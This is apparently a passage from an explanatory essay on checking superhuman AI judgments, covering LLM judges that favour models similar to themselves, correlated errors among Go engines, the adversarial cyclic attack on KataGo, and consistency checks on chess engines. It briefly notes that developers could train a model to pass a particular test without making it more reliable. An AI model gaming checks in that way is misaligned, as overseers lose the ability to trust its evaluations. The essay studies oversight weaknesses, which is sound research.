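Fifteen models that erred independently would have a correct majority about 95% of the time even if each were right on only 70% of questions. On the Colombian benchmark, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without the answer key nobody could tell which model to believe. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* raised accuracy to 60.3% with a program trained to combine answers using their similarity, the quality of the reasoning and the models' confidence. But training such a program requires questions with known answers, which people lack when they can't check the judgment.

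### When models grade other models

A model that grades another model's answers also provides a second opinion, but mistakes the two share distort its grades. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade the others, using its own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Models from the judge's own company often benefited most.

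Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of resemblance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore defined a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

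similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so independent models score 0. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their top choices.

Nine judges then graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher grades to models more similar to itself. After the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and grade was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model graded a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and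 the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The difficulty of the questions they still got wrong explained little of this trend. The models are now several generations old, so the figures don't describe current ones. The researchers also established only correlations. To show that similarity causes the biased grades, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

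### How much a second verdict should count

A unanimous verdict should count in proportion to how differently the judges work and how hard someone has tried to find a case that fools them all.

Bayes' rule puts a number on the value of a different judge. When a second engine agrees with the first, the odds that the verdict is right rise by a factor of

P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

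For strong engines, the top of this fraction is close to 1, and the bottom is the share of the first engine's errors that the second repeats. If the second repeats half of them, agreement doubles the odds. In the invented example from the previous section it repeated 81%, which gives a factor of 1.2. For Knight and Leveson's student programs the share was about 1.8%, which gives a factor of about 56. If the first judge is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 verdicts, then among the verdicts the second agrees with, it would be wrong in about 1 of every 1,200 at a factor of 1.2, and 1 of every 56,000 at a factor of 56.

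This share can be low for most positions and high for a few. On Wu's rings it seems to have been close to 100%, so the other engines' agreement added almost no evidence. No one appears to have published the share in ordinary positions for any pair of separately trained Go engines, so anyone who relies on their agreement has to guess the most important number in the calculation.

Engines with different owners, code or network types can still share a mistake, as the transformer engine's losses show. The games a network trained on may matter more. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, the adversary's estimates of who would win were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly. The adversary plays like a novice, but it had trained on games full of endangered rings, and comparing the two estimates would have given someone a reason to doubt KataGo's estimate of 99%. But nobody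 could have chosen the adversary as a judge before finding the attack.

Agreement between engines deserves more trust when it has survived a deliberate search for counterexamples than when it has only held across millions of ordinary games. Amateurs and professionals had studied their games with KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either the passing mistake or the ring error in that time. Few of those players had any reason to steer a game towards a large, endangered ring. The adversary was rewarded for every game it won, so its training favoured whatever moves made KataGo lose.

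The adversaries described so far each trained against one engine. To test agreement between engines, researchers could train an adversary against KataGo and ELF OpenGo together, and reward it only for reaching positions that both engines confidently misjudge. If the adversary found none, they could report how much computing power it had used, to give readers some idea of how hard such positions are to find.

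### Consistency tests on a single engine

Researchers can catch an engine contradicting itself without consulting another engine. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses pairs of questions whose correct answers must be related. For example, a football team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to survive its group stage. A forecaster whose probabilities break this rule has made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows which forecast is wrong.

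Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. They gave it pairs of positions that should have the same value. Some pairs differed only by a rotation or reflection of a board without pawns, and some by an exchange of the two players' sides. Others showed the board before and after a move that was either the player's only legal move or the one the engine recommended. The engine searched 400 positions for each evaluation. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

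| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and then, after its own recommended move, no chance at all. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. Stockfish, which evaluates and searches differently, also failed each type of test on some positions.

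Most of these tests would probably miss the ring error in Go. An engine that overrates a ring in every orientation gives the same wrong evaluation when the board is rotated 90 degrees, so it passes. The two-stone swap that broke a ring, described earlier, did expose the error, but Wang and colleagues designed that test because they already suspected rings.

An engine's developers could also train it to pass a particular test without making it more reliable in general. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by asking it to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but those between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers warn against trusting a model absolutely because it passes simple checks.

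### Refutations and proofs on the board

If an engine evaluates a ring as safe and an opponent then captures it, anyone who knows the rules can see that something went wrong. But the game record doesn't show whether the evaluation was wrong, or was correct and followed by a bad defence, as when KataGo failed to save its ring at move 189 of the game described earlier. To prove that a ring is lost, an attacker needs an answer to every possible defence, not only the one the engine chose. A person can follow such a proof late in the attack, when few useful defences remain, but earlier there are too many variations. An evaluation that nobody has refuted may still be wrong.

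Some groups do have a proof of safety. In 1976 David Benson published a test for groups that an opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes on every turn. For Black, the test works as follows:

1. Find every region of the board that black stones enclose, including any white stones inside it.
2. Call a region vital to a black group if all the empty points in the region are liberties of that group.
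3. Remove every black group that has fewer than two vital regions, then every region that borders on a removed group.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes. White cannot capture any of the groups that remain.

A ring around two separate empty points passes the test because each point is a vital region, but the rings in the cyclic attack fail because they don't have two eyes. Wu suspects that the networks count one eye twice, which the test can't do because it lists each region only once.

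The patch against the pass attack used a related idea, allowing KataGo to pass only when all its legal moves lay inside territory that it could not lose.

Most safe groups fail Benson's test in the middle of a game because they depend on their owner's answers to an attack, so failing it is no evidence that a group is dead. To certify that Black is winning on a 19×19 board with a 7.5-point bonus for White, someone would have to count at least 185 points that are safe for Black in this strict sense. Players seldom have that many until the game is nearly over, when they can judge who is ahead without an engine.

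A computer can find the correct result on very small boards by exhaustive search. Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5×5 board in 2002 and found that the first player can take all of it. Because the correct results are known, solved boards would be useful for counting how often several engines err on the same position. But the cyclic attack doesn't work on boards this small, so engines could get every solved position right and still share the ring error. The full board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to search exhaustively.

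Training an adversary works on the full board, but it can prove only that an engine has a weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore also ask how much computing power an attacker needs. The ninth adversary in their nine-round experiment took 26% as much compute as the network it attacked. The adversary that started from an early checkpoint took less than 5%. These figures help readers interpret the claim that no adversary has beaten an engine, which means little if the attackers used only a fraction of that compute. Tseng and colleagues also set a standard that doesn't depend on compute: an attacker should not be able to make the engine commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. All the defended engines they tested failed it.

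Mathematics has a stronger kind of certificate, as two proofs from November 2026 show. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The result implies that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the two proofs appeared on the same day and give different lower bounds on the circuit's size. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the arguments are partly alike but differ at some key steps. Each proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend, as Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* notes about its own collection of Lean proofs, but they don't have to judge the argument. The certificate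 would be just as good if only one company had produced a proof. In Go, the equivalent would be a file containing a winning reply to every defence, which a simple program could check move by move. For a ring with only a few liberties left, such a file might be quite short. For most whole-board positions in the middle game, it would be far too large to produce by any known method.
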